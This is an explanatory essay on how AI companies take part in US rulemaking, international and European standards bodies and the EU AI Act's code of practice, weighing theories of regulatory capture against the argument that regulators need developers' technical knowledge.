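# How Much Industry Participation Shapes AI Safety Standards and Rules

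## How companies take part in writing rules, and what counts as influence

When an agency limits air pollution from factories, or a committee decides how laboratories should test toys, the companies that will have to comply usually take part in the drafting. They send written comments, meet officials and lend engineers to the committees that write technical standards. AI companies now do all of this. They comment on American AI policy and send staff to the European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. They also took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

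Scholars disagree about how industry participation affects rules. Some argue that regular contact between companies and regulators leads to capture, where the regulator serves the industry it should restrain. Others argue that rules written without companies would be worse, because companies know things about their products that officials do not. Sceptics doubt that formal participation changes much either way, since officials tend to make the important choices before or after the formal procedure. Much of the dispute depends on who can act at which stage, which differs considerably between an American regulation and a technical standard.

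### The life of an American rule

Congress writes statutes in general terms and leaves federal agencies to fill in the detail through rules, which bind companies as firmly as statutes do. Unless a particular law provides otherwise, agencies follow the notice-and-comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*). The agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and must consider those comments before it issues the final rule.

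A company can try to influence a rule well before an agency proposes it. Agencies take up a subject when Congress tells them to, when an accident exposes a gap, or when somebody petitions or sues. *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), from the Office of the Federal Register, lists corporations among the usual petitioners and litigants. Agencies publish an agenda of planned rules twice a year, so a firm with a regulatory affairs department knows which rules to expect. Some agencies also issue an advance notice asking for views before proposing a rule, or invite the affected groups to negotiate a draft together.

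Most contact at this early stage is informal. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, a study of air pollution rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) explain why it matters so much. Courts expect a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, and an agency that changes the rule too much must publish a new notice and start again. Staff therefore try to nearly finish the rule before the public sees it, and for that they need facts about industrial processes that the industry holds. "We help them; they help us," one agency staffer said. Agencies generally need not record the letters, calls, meetings and shared drafts from this stage in the public file.

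The proposal then appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It contains the text that would become law and a nonbinding preamble that gives the agency's reasons and data. The public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and 180 or more for a complicated rule. The agency must base its decision on the data, expert opinion and argument in the record, not on the number of comments for and against. A hundred thousand identical emails can therefore matter less than one well-documented submission, and a company with measurements from its own plant is well placed to write one. Once the proposal is published, officials must also log ex parte meetings, which are private meetings with an interested party about the rule, as Wagner and colleagues note.

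After the comment period, the agency can drop the rule, publish a revised proposal, or issue a final rule. The preamble to a final rule must respond to the significant comments. Even if the binding text doesn't change, the preamble is useful to a company because it shows how the agency interprets the rule and may contain a reassurance that the company can cite later.

The White House also reviews significant rules, once as proposals and again in final form. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) checks the agency's estimate of costs and benefits and makes sure that the rule fits the President's policy. Ronald Reagan set up this review in 1981, and Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 still governs it. An order in the Federal Register (2025) extended it to independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission. Anyone may ask to meet OIRA while it is reviewing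 a rule, under the terms in its *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings*. Meetings last half an hour and take place by telephone or video. Officials listen and may ask for clarification, but they do not show visitors the draft. OIRA publishes the attendees' names and any documents they provide. An argument that a company makes only at such a meeting does not count as a comment, and the agency need not consider it.

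This channel is now more limited for rules that remove burdens. According to Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push To Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025), a law firm's note to its clients, the White House cut the normal 90-day review to a presumptive 28 days for deregulatory actions, and to 14 days for repealing or revising rules it considers plainly unlawful. In at least one EPA case, OIRA finished its review early and cancelled meetings that people had requested.

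A company that dislikes the final rule can sue. Courts may strike a rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers or skipped a required step. In general, only those who raised a point in written comments may press it in court, so lawyers often write comments with a later lawsuit in mind. A lawsuit also reopens negotiation, because the company and the agency's lawyers can discuss a settlement in confidence. The settlement may lead to new guidance on enforcement or another round of rulemaking. Wagner and colleagues cite a finding by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese that nearly half the petitions against the EPA in the federal appeals court in Washington between 1979 and 1990 ended in voluntary dismissal before any oral hearing. That figure doesn't show what either side conceded. Companies can also ask Congress to cancel a rule through a resolution that the President signs.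 Congress did this 42 times between 1996 and April 2026, according to its audit agency, GAO.

Some rules skip much of this process. Guidance documents, grants, contracts and foreign affairs are exempt from the comment requirement, and an agency may also claim "good cause" where comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It can then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and accept comments afterwards. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes a much wider use of these exceptions since 2025, mostly to repeal or loosen rules. Firms that wanted the old rule gone benefit quickly, but competitors that had planned their investments around it find out too late to object.

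### How a technical standard comes about

A standard is a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. The most important bodies here are ISO and IEC, which work internationally and run a joint committee on information technology, and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. Their members are national organisations, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in Britain. To take part, a company joins the relevant committee of its national organisation and works through it to reach the European and international committees.

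The process starts with a proposal for a new project, called a work item. Anyone may suggest one, but most proposals come through the national members and some come from the European Commission, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*. If enough members are willing to take part, a technical committee takes the project on. All 34 member countries must then freeze national work on the same subject, a rule known as standstill, so a firm that had hoped for a German or French standard must argue for its position at European level. The work item also fixes the scope, so a company that wants a topic left unregulated can most easily keep it out at this stage.

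A working group of experts writes the draft. The national organisations nominate these experts, most of whom come from companies, universities, public authorities or consultancies. ISO's guide for committee members, ISO (2020), says that working groups decide by consensus and never vote. In the European system, the convenor, who chairs the group, judges when the experts have reached consensus and asks them to confirm it, according to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*. A few people who attend every meeting and bring prepared text can shape a document a great deal at this stage, because amending an existing paragraph is far easier than writing a new one.

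Mirror committees, one in each participating country, work out the national position. In its procedural rules, ISO/IEC (2026) asks national organisations to take account of all interests at home and to make their position known early. It calls raising a substantial point for the first time at an international meeting counter-productive, because the other delegations have no chance to consult. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several mirror committees and so help form more than one national position.

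The finished draft goes out for public enquiry. In ISO, members have 12 weeks to vote and comment, and the draft passes if two-thirds of the participating committee members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative (Standards Norway, 2024). The joint ISO and IEC committees give every country one vote, while CEN and CENELEC give larger countries more weight. In Europe, anyone with an interest may comment through the national organisations, which also cast the votes. CEN lets ANEC (consumers), ECOS (environmental groups) and ETUC (trade unions) submit an opinion on a European draft, but they have no vote.

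Experts then accept, modify or reject each comment. Outsiders rarely see their replies, whereas an American agency must print its replies in the preamble to the final rule. Unless the enquiry produced full approval, the revised European draft goes to a formal vote. By then, nobody can change its contents, according to Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)*. National organisations must adopt the published standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The European bodies review each standard within five years, when participants can argue over it again.

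ISO and IEC define consensus in their Guide 2 as general agreement without sustained opposition, on substantial issues, from any important part of the interests concerned. This doesn't require unanimity, but a majority isn't enough. Committees must also resolve substantial objections and allow time to do so. These rules give a determined objector considerable power, because a company that keeps raising the same technical complaint can delay a requirement or negotiate a weaker version, even when most of the committee supports it. They do little for groups with nobody on the committee, because opposition has to be sustained to count.

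Attendance costs money, and the standards bodies do not pay their experts. Dues from national organisations fund most of the Geneva headquarters. Whoever sends an expert, usually an employer, covers the travel and working hours, often over several years. A large technology company can absorb this as one or two salaries, while a consumer group may be able to follow only one committee. Outsiders also find it hard to check who attended, because many institutions publish nothing on who proposed a standard or helped to draft it. This is partly why Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 specialists in AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* It is also why researchers have studied the membership of the European committee on AI.

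### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. Some standards spread because products would not work together without them. Safety and ethics standards usually need outside pressure, and Roberts and Ziosi describe several sources of it. Governments can make a standard mandatory by citing it in legislation, and large customers can require certificates from their suppliers. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, though with broad exceptions.

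The EU uses a softer mechanism, the harmonised standard. Legislators write the essential requirements into law in general terms. The Commission then asks CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI to write a standard that supplies the detail, and consultants check the draft against the law. If the Commission accepts the standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, a product that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but it then bears the expense and uncertainty of doing so.

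Article 40 of the AI Act applies this approach to AI. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, use the example of Article 10, which requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias and take appropriate steps against it. What counts as appropriate will depend largely on the standards. Davis and Schmidt object that this leaves contested moral questions to bodies with mainly technical expertise, though they grant that it keeps the law flexible and that critics have struggled to propose something better. The standards also matter commercially, because one clause can determine which tests a developer must run on every product it sells in Europe.

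### Codes of practice and risk frameworks

The AI Act also provides for a code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way for developers of general-purpose AI to meet their duties. Its purpose is similar to that of a harmonised standard, but the drafting process is different. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to draft the code, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on successive versions. National delegations did not vote on it, and the drafters did not have to resolve every substantial objection before moving on. The code also has a weaker legal effect, because it does not by itself create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. Developers may still rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard covers the same duties.

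A risk framework is even further from being law. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that issues technical guidance and does not regulate. It describes how organisations can find and manage the risks of AI systems. NIST held workshops and took comments on drafts, much as a regulator would, but because the framework was not a binding rule, NIST had no legal duty to answer each significant criticism, and an unhappy company had little to challenge in court. Such a document gains force only when others adopt it, for instance when a legislature refers to it or a government buyer writes it into a contract. Several AI developers have also published their own safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find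 them.

### Participation, alignment, influence and capture

Participation means taking part in making a rule or standard, whether by submitting comments, attending meetings, sitting on committees or drafting text. Alignment is agreement between what a participant asked for and what the final text contains, whatever the cause. Influence is a change in the final text that would not have happened without the participant. Accounts of lobbying easily confuse the three, usually by treating the fact that a company got what it asked for as proof of influence.

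Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers report serious accidents within 24 hours. Halden, a developer, comments that it needs 72 hours, and the final rule allows 72. The agency's staff had settled on 72 hours before reading any comments, because a cybersecurity rule for the same companies already used that figure and they wanted one deadline for both. Halden participated, and the final rule matches its request, but it had no influence because the rule would have been the same without its comment.

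If the staff instead meant to keep 24 hours until they learned from Halden's accident logs that most first-day reports turn out to be wrong, then Halden did influence the rule. It could also have done so without any visible change, for example if its objections stopped the agency from tightening the deadline to 12 hours. In all of these cases, an outsider can't observe the rule the agency would have written without Halden, so statistical studies of rulemaking all have to use some substitute for it.

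Influence alone falls well short of capture. According to Wagner and colleagues, people who worried about capture in the 1960s and 1970s mostly had in mind financial inducements such as gifts, bribes and the prospect of a job in the industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss give a broader and more demanding definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Regulation, in the law or in its application, must shift consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the interest of the regulated industry, and the industry must have caused the shift by its own intent and action. If an administration won office on a promise to deregulate and then loosens a rule for its own reasons, that is not capture under this definition, even if companies welcome the change. The definition also covers cases without money or favours, such as information capture, in which companies gain control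 over a rule by submitting more technical material than others can read or answer.

Halden's logs would not meet the test, because a single rule is not a pattern and, if the logs are accurate, the longer deadline probably serves the public as well as the company. The answer could be different if Halden and its competitors selected misleading logs in one rulemaking after another. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where industry pressure reduces the benefit of a rule that is still worth having. Showing either kind requires an account of what the public interest called for, independent of what the agency did, so people who agree on every fact about Halden's comment may still disagree about whether 72 hours is too long.

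## The case that participation becomes capture

Most people who argue that participation turns into capture assume that officials are honest and companies obey the law. They argue that companies have far more reason to take part than anyone else, hold facts the agency needs, and can submit more of those facts than other groups can check. After years of contact, they say, officials start to see the problem as the industry does. A regulator could therefore end up serving the industry without anyone there taking a bribe or intending that result.

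### Concentrated stakes

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He began with how much each side had to gain or lose. By his figures, American quotas on imported oil cost the country at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 a person. Hardly anyone will study oil policy to save $25, but the refiners stood to gain billions and could hire people to defend the quotas. A politician who opposed the quotas could expect to get little credit from motorists and to face a well-funded opponent at the next election.

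Small groups also organise more easily. Everyone in a group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they contributed, so each member is tempted to let the others contribute. According to ProMarket (2021), a website on business and politics, Stigler adopted the economist Mancur Olson's conclusion that small groups of producers overcome this problem better than scattered consumers do.

George Stigler expected industries to prefer protection from competitors to cash, since new firms would claim part of any subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938. His best statistical evidence came from the limits that every state placed on truck weights in the early 1930s. These tended to be tighter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most directly with trains, and looser where farmers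 owned many trucks. A second test, of when states began to license eleven occupations, gave much weaker results, and more than half of its coefficients were not statistically significant.

Stigler was writing about votes, campaign money and legislation. His article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. People who apply his article to participation extend its reasoning to the detailed rules made under a statute. If few voters follow a debate on oil quotas, fewer still will read a proposed rule on leaking valves or spend three years on a standards committee. AI policy shows this imbalance. Industry hired 85% of the AI lobbyists in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei, Ezell and colleagues cite in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024).

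Critics reply that industries are divided. In Stigler's truck study, railways and farmers were on opposite sides, and the oil quotas he describes gave the smallest refineries about three times as much as the largest, relative to what they processed. Opponents of industry can organise too. Wagner and colleagues quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who wrote in 1980 that the EPA had faced as many complaints and lawsuits from environmentalists as from industry. But rivalry between companies protects the public only when one of them wants roughly what the public wants, and motorists paid for the oil quotas however the refiners divided them.

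### Information capture

Lopsided attendance matters more because agencies often lack enough facts of their own. For that reason, EPA staff turned to the industry for data on factory processes before they proposed a rule. A company that supplies such data can choose which facts to provide and when.

Wendy Wagner, who led the EPA study, had already described the further problem of excessive material in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010). She points out that American law sets no limit on how much participants may submit and in practice rewards them for submitting too much. A company's lawyers put in every point they might need in a later lawsuit, and the agency's staff have to read it all. Neither Congress nor the courts required anyone to sort or condense the material. A consumer group with one analyst then faces thousands of pages of engineering detail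 and may give up, even if nothing the company submitted is false.

The difficulty with this argument is that length alone doesn't show whether a submission is meant to exhaust the reader or contains what the agency needs. It is also unclear whether AI companies are flooding agencies with material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found that, after adjusting for length, businesses commenting on American AI policy supplied less evidence than other commenters. But they measured evidence by counting citations and references, which could miss unpublished company data.

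### Cultural capture

James Kwak, a legal scholar, developed the idea of cultural capture to explain why financial regulators were so lenient before the 2008 crisis. According to ProMarket's summary of his account, officials tend to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people with high status, and people in their social and professional networks. An official at a banking agency may have studied with the bankers, admire them, and hear their view of a rule socially long before reading a critic's. The industry can then get what it wants without offering the official anything, because the official sincerely believes that deregulation serves the public. Engstrom (2013) calls this a "creeping colonization of ideas".

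Kwak admits that cultural capture is hard to prove. Regulatory decisions have many causes, and good data on officials' social lives barely exist, he writes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that he had also struggled to separate cultural capture from "plain old ideology". An official may have favoured light regulation before meeting a lobbyist, or changed position because the lobbyist had a good argument. The idea also fits awkwardly with Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent. A bank that deliberately cultivates an official meets that condition, but two people who happen to have attended the same university don't.

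The main objection to the capture argument is that agencies have missions. People who choose to work on pollution or drug safety usually care about it, and their colleagues, the courts and the governing statute all push them to take it seriously. Tran and colleagues also note that agencies often cite comments from wealthy groups while rejecting them. A mission is a weaker defence against capture at an agency whose job includes promoting the industry, or at one so new that it has to recruit its experts from the companies.

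### Why AI may be more exposed

Much of what a regulator would want to know about an AI model, including the training data and the results of internal tests, is on the developer's own computers, and the developer decides how much of it to release. By contrast, an inspector can measure a factory's smoke from outside the fence. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The technology also changes quickly, so anything an agency learns for one rule may be out of date by the next.

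Universities might normally supply independent expertise, but few can afford the computing power needed for research on large models, so academics often depend on companies for access. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues describe posts that let scholars draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name, and note that large technology companies sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms. Such ties don't show that any finding is wrong, but they do influence which questions researchers can study, and a regulator looking for a second opinion may struggle to find someone who has never worked with the industry.

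People also move between government and industry. Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder and adviser of the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for looser treatment under the EU's AI Act. An aide to Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, left for a policy job at Microsoft. Companies have also helped pay for technically trained staff in Congress. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that such staff make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Proponents of the capture view attribute this to industry influence, but it could equally be because people who understand the technology can recognise a bad proposal.

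### What experts on AI policy reported

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to find out which channels matter in practice. Their interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. Nobody they contacted worked at a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. The table lists some of these channels and the number of interviews in which experts named each one.

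| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or assist researchers whose work reaches officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or selectively release facts | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
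| Media capture | Influence coverage through sponsorship and relationships | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Information overload | Submit more than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt the work of a standards body | 1 |

Agenda-setting comes well ahead of the mechanism that Wagner described. Interviewees gave examples of companies telling politicians that regulation would hand victory to China, or publishing their own safety policies early so that these become the starting point for any law. They said some companies prefer to argue about technical details, where the companies hold the data. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

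These counts reflect which channels experts find important, but they don't measure how much any channel changed a law. The sample was small and not random, and the list itself may have prompted some answers. The study also gives less support to the capture view than its title suggests. Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, and nobody said regulators had come to identify with the industry, as Kwak believed financial regulators had. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One of them thought the idea didn't apply when a training run costs a billion dollars, presumably because the cost already keeps most rivals out.

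### Safety research as an argument for voluntary rules

Later work has looked more closely at how companies set the agenda. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) focus on safety technology itself. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how programmers designed file-sharing networks around copyright law. A company may use technology to avoid an existing law, or it may try to change future law. Yew and Judge see avoidance in a 2018 deal between Google and Mastercard, which used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. Google could say that neither company saw the other's personal data, and so argue that the deal raised few problems under privacy law.

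Their main example of the second is evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Developers rely on these tests in their own safety frameworks, but some of the same developers have told governments that the science of evaluation is immature. OpenAI made this point in 2023, and Anthropic told California that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities then fund better evaluations, often with industry support. This makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific, while governments hold off on binding rules until the science matures.

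A company could sincerely believe that a test is good enough to make a developer pause a release but too unreliable to write into a statute. Yew and Judge accept that the technologies may protect people as promised. Their evidence is mostly company letters, policies and publicity, so it shows what companies argued but not whether any legislature held back as a result. Critics of the industry still find the timing revealing. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that the companies cooperated with government safety testing, but much of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have required documentation and review from the largest developers.

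Birhane and colleagues tried to count such tactics. They sorted them into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification, in 16% of articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. The totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appears in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection shared by the researchers' own circle, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Their list also includes breaches of copyright and privacy law, which have little to do with participation. They say they did not measure how much capture occurs.

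### Laws that pass over industry protest

Strict laws would be rare if industries usually acquired their own regulation, but legislatures regularly pass laws that powerful companies oppose. Stigler treated strict laws, such as the special taxes on whiskey and playing cards, as exceptions that occur because other groups are sometimes stronger. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models even though companies lobbied against this. In its 2021 submission on the draft, Google asked the EU to leave out open-source software, and the final text exempts much of it, though not high-risk systems. Google also warned that privacy technology would make the draft's rules on datasets hard to meet, and the final text contains no explicit exemption for that. The open-source exemption matches Google's request, but this doesn't show that Google caused it, since smaller open-source developers had their own reasons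 to want it.

*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) explains how the economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version of Stigler's theory. A rule can make people safer and still favour large firms, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Peltzman cites the American requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which established manufacturers can afford more easily than small innovators. He makes a similar point about the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer but led many smaller ones to close or sell.

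Dickinson (2026) uses this reasoning in *Law Proofing the Future* to oppose most new AI-specific laws. Dickinson argues that large technology companies would help write them, so courts should instead apply general law on matters such as fraud and injury. By contrast, most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared that companies would secure weak rules or none.

A weakness of the theory is that both sides can describe the outcome they dislike as capture. If a strict rule counts as capture because it burdens small rivals, and a lenient one counts because it spares large companies, no rule could be evidence against the theory. Carpenter and Moss's test avoids this by requiring a judgment of what the public interest called for, but that will be hard to agree on for AI. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals that AI regulation should achieve.

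## The case that regulators need what companies know

Supporters and critics of close industry involvement agree that companies hold facts officials lack, but supporters see this as a reason for that involvement. They argue that if good rules depend on those facts, an agency that keeps companies at a distance will set requirements that don't work, cost more than they should, or address the wrong cause.

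*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) gives the fullest version of this argument. Before writing a safety rule, officials have to know what causes the harm, what companies could do about it, and what would happen if the law made them do it. After a series of blowouts in Firestone tyres, American road safety officials had to work out how much heat, underinflation, the tyres and the vehicles had each contributed. When deciding on airbags, officials had to consider the lives saved, but also that a higher price might stop people from buying newer, safer cars and that the bags could injure children.

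Universities and government scientists can study a pollutant's health effects as well as any company can, but they are at a disadvantage in working out how a particular factory could emit less of it. The company owns the production process and has years of test results and complaints. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering whether to regulate tobacco, its commissioner, David Kessler, asked an agency laboratory to find out whether manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes. Staff repeated the tests hundreds of times and learned nothing useful. Kessler then found much better information inside the industry.

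Companies are also better at predicting what a rule will do. A carmaker knows how long it takes to fit a new part into its production schedule, and whether making cars lighter to save fuel would make them less safe in a crash. This is one reason to publish a proposed rule before it becomes law. An agency can fix an unworkable deadline in a draft fairly easily, but changing a final rule usually means starting another rulemaking.

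Companies don't always share what they know, however. Tobacco companies knew cigarettes were dangerous, and chemical companies knew about the health risks of vinyl chloride, decades before the government did. Companies may also avoid finding out about a cheaper or safer process if they expect the law would then require them to use it.

### Why companies stay silent, and when they talk

Coglianese and colleagues treat disclosure as a game between competitors. An agency can use what one company reveals about a hazard to regulate the whole industry, and nobody can take the information back. In the simplest version, with two identical companies, each would disclose if it expected the other to, but both stay silent because they know that each does best when neither discloses.

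Companies are less likely to stay silent when a rule would cost one of them much more than another. Suppose two factories release the same solvent. The first can cut its emissions for $2 million and the second for $20 million. If the second has to raise its prices, the first expects to gain $5 million from customers who switch. The first would be $3 million better off if it told the agency that the cut was feasible and the agency then required it. Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to look for such differences, and to create them where they don't exist.

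They go further than most defenders of industry participation, arguing that letting a single company partly "capture" a regulator may serve the public if the company in return shares information that improves the rule.

The model assumes that a company either tells the whole truth or says nothing, which Coglianese and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Critics of industry worry more about companies that share only the facts that suit them. The low-cost factory has reason to reveal that the cut is possible, but also to understate what it would cost everyone else. The model is therefore more useful for predicting which company will talk than for judging whether officials should believe it.

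### Lobbying as a subsidy

Officials and legislators may also need help with work they already want to do. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from the observation that lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying were a way to buy votes or change minds, lobbyists should concentrate on undecided legislators and opponents.

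Hall and Deardorff attribute this to legislators' limited time and staff. A legislator may care about ten issues and have enough staff to work seriously on three. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and news of how colleagues plan to vote makes it easier to work on one of the other seven. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant because it is most useful to a legislator who also puts in effort. The legislator's opinions stay the same, but the office does more on the lobbyist's issue.

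Such help can be influence in the strict sense even though the company has persuaded nobody, because without it the legislator would have held the same view but not acted on it. Studies that look only for changed minds or votes will therefore miss much of what lobbying does.

Hall and Miler applied the idea to agency rules. Challenging an agency's decision is difficult for legislators, who usually have little expertise and weak incentives to do it, yet they often try. Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists make these challenges possible by helping legislators who already share their view. A company that dislikes a draft rule can thus give a sympathetic member of Congress the technical case against it, and the agency then has to consider the risk of an investigation as well as the company's comment.

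One objection is that not everyone can afford to give such help. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made this point about Hall and Deardorff's model, according to a summary by the journalist Matt Yglesias in the Marginal Revolution blog post *A model of political corruption* (2011). Legislators arrive in Washington with several causes. They get help mainly with the causes that wealthy interests also support, so they gradually spend more of their time on those. For example, a senator might care equally about AI research funding and compensation for people harmed by AI systems. If developers offer expert help with the first and nobody offers much with the second, the senator may achieve a good deal on funding and very little on compensation without changing position. The subsidy theory therefore explains why lobbying can be useful to each official who receives it, but gives no reason to think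 that the overall result is balanced.

### What former regulators and standards experts report

Rachel Topazian, Emma McGinty and Shelley Hearne surveyed 115 former EPA regulators in a 2024 study. Tran and colleagues report that the respondents valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, which suggests that officials find comments useful as a source of knowledge.

But former officials have some reason to remember their work as guided by evidence, and what they say they value may differ from what changed a rule. The finding also concerns the content of a comment, regardless of who sent it. A university with good measurements could meet the standard as well as a manufacturer, and companies that comment on AI policy cite fewer sources than most other organisations. Evidence from interested parties is also not always good. Tran and colleagues cite a study of comments on FDA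 tobacco rules in which opponents relied more than supporters on sources that had not passed peer review or had conflicts of interest.

For technical standards, the main worry is that the intended users will ignore a document they had little part in writing. Roberts and Ziosi examined this in their 50 interviews, published in June 2025, using standards for fairness in large language models as a test case. Insiders tend to favour their own institution, and one interviewee remarked that "to some standards-makers, everything looks like a nail". Roberts and Ziosi therefore interviewed standards users and people at rival organisations as well as committee members.

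Interviewees said that few organisations had adopted international AI standards other than ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. This was partly because industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up, publish guidance and tests that serve much the same purpose. These groups and institutes work more closely with the leading developers than the standards bodies do, and they work faster. An ISO standard takes between 18 months and three years.

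Another problem was that most existing methods for reducing bias suit systems that sort cases into categories, such as software that accepts or rejects job applicants. A tester can count how many people from each group such software accepts. A language model writes open-ended text, serves thousands of different uses and changes with frequent updates, so there is often no single outcome to count. Several leading developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees that had to deal with this problem.

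The interviews therefore give the knowledge argument some support, but they don't show that more developers on the committees would have produced better or more widely used standards. Interviewees also blamed weak incentives. A company has to follow internet standards to connect to the network, but it can run a chatbot without a fairness standard. Large technology companies also already had plenty of influence. One interviewee said these companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while people from civil society struggle to find five. Adding seats for industry would therefore do little unless the new members were the developers whose experience the committees lacked.

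Opening the committees to more people also has drawbacks. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. Some said that efforts to include more groups had slowed the work because new members reopened questions that the others had almost agreed on. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the standards bodies should concentrate on general procedures for well-understood problems and leave detailed, fast-changing test methods to industry groups and government institutes.

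Some of the disputed questions were about law rather than engineering. American employment practice uses a "four-fifths rule", under which a hiring process looks suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. One interviewee said it would be illegal in Britain to deploy a system built to a standard based on this rule. Developers can report how often their models treat groups differently, but a committee can't determine from those reports how much difference the law should allow.

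### A requirement that needs developers' data

An invented case shows where developers' knowledge of AI systems would be hardest to replace. Suppose a government wants chatbots to refuse requests for help with making chemical weapons. Halden, the developer in the earlier example, runs a filter on every request, and its engineers can adjust how strict it is. About 1,000 of the 100 million requests Halden receives each day are dangerous.

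| Filter setting | Dangerous requests blocked per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 950 of 1,000 | 1,000,000 (about 1%) |
| Lenient | 800 of 1,000 | 100,000 (about 0.1%) |

An outside organisation could estimate the middle column by writing a few thousand dangerous questions, sending them to the chatbot and counting the refusals. MLCommons already publishes safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. But the last column depends on what ordinary users ask, which is recorded in Halden's private logs. Chemistry students, for example, may ask questions that look much like the dangerous ones. A rule that required every developer to block 95% of dangerous requests could stop a million harmless requests a day at Halden alone, and nobody outside the company would know this when the rule was written.

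The government still has to decide whether catching 150 more dangerous requests is worth 900,000 more mistaken refusals. Halden's data informs that decision, but Halden has no special authority to make it. It also has a commercial reason to prefer the lenient setting, and it could choose a week of logs that makes the strict setting look worse than it is.

### Whether regulators can get the knowledge another way

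Critics of close involvement say that a government can get such facts without letting companies help write the rule, by ordering companies to disclose them, hiring its own experts, or paying independent testers.

Environmental regulators use company data, in-house research and academic research. Meyer, Boxer and colleagues (2026), in *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health*, explain that American law requires safety data before a company may register a pesticide. When Congress told the EPA to consider the combined risk of pesticides that act in the same way, the agency's scientists filled a gap by producing extensive data on mixtures of pyrethroids, a common group of insecticides. Academic research, including studies of combined effects, helped lay the foundation for the EPA's 2024 drinking water limits on six PFAS, which are industrial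 chemicals.

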